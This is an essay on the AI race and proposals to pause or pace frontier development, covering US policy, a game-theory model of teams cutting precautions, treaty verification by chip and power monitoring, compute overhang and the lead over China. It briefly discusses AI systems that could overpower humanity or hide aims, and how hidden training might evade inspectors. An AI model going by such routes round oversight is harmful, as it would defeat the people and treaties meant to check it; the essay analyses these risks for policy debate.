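The US government has consistently preferred competition. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* describes a plan that treats winning the AI race as a matter of national security. At a summit in India in February 2026, American officials rejected global governance of AI in favour of national "sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems, but the government did not publish the framework. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish it and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access.

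On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". The one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations", though the vice president said that day that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Amodei, who signed the accord, told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks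 treated it as the answer to the safety problem. That same month the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so its dislike of global governance does not rule out all cooperation.

The strongest argument for racing comes from the fast-feedback view. Suppose one country is six months ahead when AI takes over AI research, and progress then becomes ten times faster. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader will have made five years of progress at the old rate. If this gave the leader a decisive military or economic advantage, the rival could have to live permanently on the leader's terms. But the leader benefits only if it can control what it has built and keep its rival from stealing it, even at that pace. Katzke and Futerman base their objection to the race on the danger that the leader would fail to do so.

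Someone who makes the case for competition will therefore find it hard to argue both that being first by six months is decisive and that AI is a normal technology for which ordinary regulation will be enough. If AI is a normal technology, the lead matters much less, because a country benefits mainly from using AI widely and well, and it has decades to catch up.

### How a race wears down caution

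*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of how competition affects safety when teams race to build the first powerful AI. In the two-team version, each team has a random skill level x between 0 and a maximum m, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the higher x − s finishes first. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which both teams value at 0. Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and its rival's at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them, ranging from 0, when neither team minds who wins, to 1, when a team considers its rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

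Suppose both teams know each other's skill and one is ahead by d. When the leader takes precaution s, the other team can overtake by cutting its own precaution to just below s − d. It would then have won a prize worth s − d to it, whereas letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as s × e is no larger than d. The leader therefore takes as much precaution as it can without provoking its rival:

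*s = d ÷ e, or 1 if that is smaller*

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's precaution is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity to 0.25 cuts that chance to 20%. If the two teams are level, neither takes any precaution and disaster is certain. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster.

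Their most surprising result concerns information. They conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and about their own. Working out the average chance of disaster for two teams gives a more mixed picture:

| What each team knows | e = 1, m = 1 | e = 0.5, m = 1 | e = 1, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team's skill | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 56% | 33% |
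| Both teams' skill | 67% | 42% | 42% |

In every column, teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that might be either ahead or behind has less reason to take risks. But AI companies already know how good their own models are, so they can only choose whether to learn about their rivals. The last two rows show that learning this can make them safer, make them less safe or change nothing. A team can be careful if it learns that it is far ahead, but it will cut corners if it learns that the race is close. Which effect is larger depends on how hostile the teams are and how much skill matters compared with haste.

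This bears on OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity figures. Pachocki acknowledged that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", and two companies that learn they are level may both speed up. But the model leaves out agreements, and companies can't keep to a common limit if they can't see each other's progress. Publishing the figures makes most sense alongside such a limit and is riskier without one. The model also helps explain why supporters of pacing often also want export controls on chips, since a longer lead gives the leader room for caution.

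### What an inspector could check

Outsiders can check some limits much more easily than others. Suppose a treaty forbids any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a good chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. To break the limit within 90 days, a cheat needs

*10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 32,000 chips*

These chips use about 1.4 kilowatts each with cooling, or some 45 megawatts in total, as much as tens of thousands of homes. An inspector can find such a site from chip sales, power bills and satellite pictures. But if better methods cut the computing power needed by two-thirds every year, about 320 chips will do the same job after a little over four years, and they fit into an ordinary office building. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares set their chip limit so low and also want to ban research on better methods. The research ban is the hardest part of the treaty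 to verify, because researchers can work on an idea without using many chips.

A closed research loop is also hard to detect from outside. A building full of chips might be serving customers, testing new ideas or running a million automated researchers, and only someone with access to the company's records could tell which. A waiting period is similarly hard to verify, because an inspector has to know when a model was finished and which jobs it has worked on since. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that embedded evaluators can find this out, but countries will be reluctant to let a foreign power's inspectors that close to their most valuable secrets.

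Even with good access, evaluators can't force a company to comply. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Anthropic could remove most of what METR had found most informative, and METR could only complain. Amodei's later proposal partly answers this objection because it would let testers block both training and release, but Congress would have to pass it.

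Verification does not have to be perfect if cheating gains little. A country that secretly keeps 1% of its chips would fall far behind in an ordinary race over computing power, but it might keep up in a race over software, where a small group of automated researchers could find methods that make the other 99% unnecessary. If the fast-feedback view is right, there is more reason to pause, but a pause is also harder to verify.

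### Chips and ideas that pile up

The oldest objection to a pause is that it only postpones progress, which then arrives all at once. Suppose training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each triple every year, and governments forbid large training runs for one year but restrict nothing else. Companies keep buying chips and testing ideas on small models. When the year ends, the first company to resume can train a model with nine times the effective compute of its last one. Without the pause, it would have reached that level earlier, perhaps through four models, each with about 1.7 times the effective compute of the one before.

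In this example, the pause has some use because it delayed progress by up to a year. But it also meant that developers skipped the three intermediate models, in which people could have found faults while the stakes were lower. Whether the delay is worth that loss depends on what people do with the extra time.

The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. If it also stops work on better algorithms, the first new model has only three times the effective compute. If it also stops companies from adding chips, there is no jump, but stopping both for long would take something close to the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want. Even without a rule, investors would probably slow the growth in chips, since they would pay less for data centres that could not train new models. The jump could be larger if companies used their existing models to develop new methods throughout the pause.

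Pacing largely avoids this problem. At the same growth rates, the chips and ideas that accumulate during Anthropic's six-week delay raise effective compute to about 1.3 times its starting level, which is less than one ordinary step. A series of limits like those Altman and Brockman propose would also restrict a company that had stored up improvements, because it could move up only to the next limit. That protection depends on how accurate the measure is, and a company could store up gains in reinforcement learning that perplexity does not capture.

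### The length of the lead over China

According to Parekh, Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China, so a company or country can withstand one delay of that length but not many.

Amodei hoped that slowing down would gain a year or two. That is at least as long as the United States' lead over China, and perhaps four times as long, so slowing down alone while China kept its present pace would use up the whole lead. His plan therefore depends on lengthening the lead or getting China to slow down too. He wants tighter export controls to lengthen the lead, and Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has ways to restrain China other than staying ahead of it. But export controls may make Chinese leaders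 less willing to negotiate, because an agreement to slow down would look like another way of keeping them behind.

The time lag can also change, because a follower's speed depends partly on learning what the leader has already shown to be possible, and sometimes on copying its methods. If the leader slows down, there is less to copy, and the follower will slow down somewhat as it gets close, though nobody can be sure by how much. The estimate of six to twelve months also covers only models that outsiders can see or that American companies know about, so a secret Chinese programme could be closer. Supporters of racing infer from this uncertainty that the United States can't risk any delay, while supporters of a treaty infer that it can't rely on a lead it is unable to measure.

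### Does safety research need stronger models?

Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to be worth pausing to study, but he calls current ones an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. Supporters of continued development have usually concluded that safety researchers need access to the most capable systems, and that a pause would leave them studying outdated problems.

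But an almost endless gold mine will also keep researchers busy for a long time, so Amodei's description supports stopping at the current level at least as well as it supports moving on slowly. To reject a pause, he must also claim that researchers will learn things from the next generation that they can't learn from this one, and learn them early enough. That is plausible for faults that appear only in more capable systems, but less plausible for the many faults that companies have already found in present models and have not learned to remove.

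Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no amount of practice on weaker models would prepare people for a system able to overpower humanity, because people cannot learn from a failure that kills them. If they are right, a short pause would also be of little use. They accept this and want a pause that lasts until people understand minds far better, perhaps with the help of technology that makes human researchers more intelligent.

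Anthropic's 14-day rule partly avoids the disagreement by giving safety researchers the stronger model first. Two weeks helps only a little, though the work can go quickly. The Straits Times reports that during the longer delay in pre-training, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and Parekh adds that its models found many of them. Alignment may gain less than security, since a program can often confirm that a security flaw is gone, while nobody has an equally good test for whether a model has a hidden aim.

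### Whose interests the warnings serve

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can set off a race to the bottom, and grants that the concern may be genuine. But Karpf points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it down. The leading company has an obvious interest in a rule that keeps every company in its current position. Karpf adds that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, which went ahead in November. OpenAI did delay its listing, until it could "make confident safety decisions" as Altman put it, though Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

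Warnings can also serve as advertising, because a technology powerful enough to end the world sounds valuable. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Its shares rose about 8% on the day it announced its delays. One day's price change is poor evidence of what investors thought of the announcement, but they evidently did not see it as a disaster for the business.

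The other side has interests too. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every company in the race, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with Amodei's first essay when the heads of the leading AI companies endorsed it. Politicians who have promised voters American dominance gain nothing from hearing that it is dangerous. Excluding everyone with a personal interest would leave hardly anyone with inside knowledge in the debate.

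It is more useful to ask what a company would have to give up under its own proposal. A promise to stop if everybody else stops requires nothing of the company until they do. Anthropic, unlike its rivals, is giving something up by pausing releases, delaying a model and moving capability researchers to security work. But it waits 14 days while recommending 60 to 90. A company that sincerely wanted a longer wait but feared falling behind would do this, and so would one that wanted credit for a rule it never expected to have to follow.

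A bill in Congress would help tell them apart, because Anthropic would have to support or oppose specific penalties and a specific number of days. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Republicans in Congress have done little. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that this could change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses, although the White House may be unreceptive to any bill they pass.
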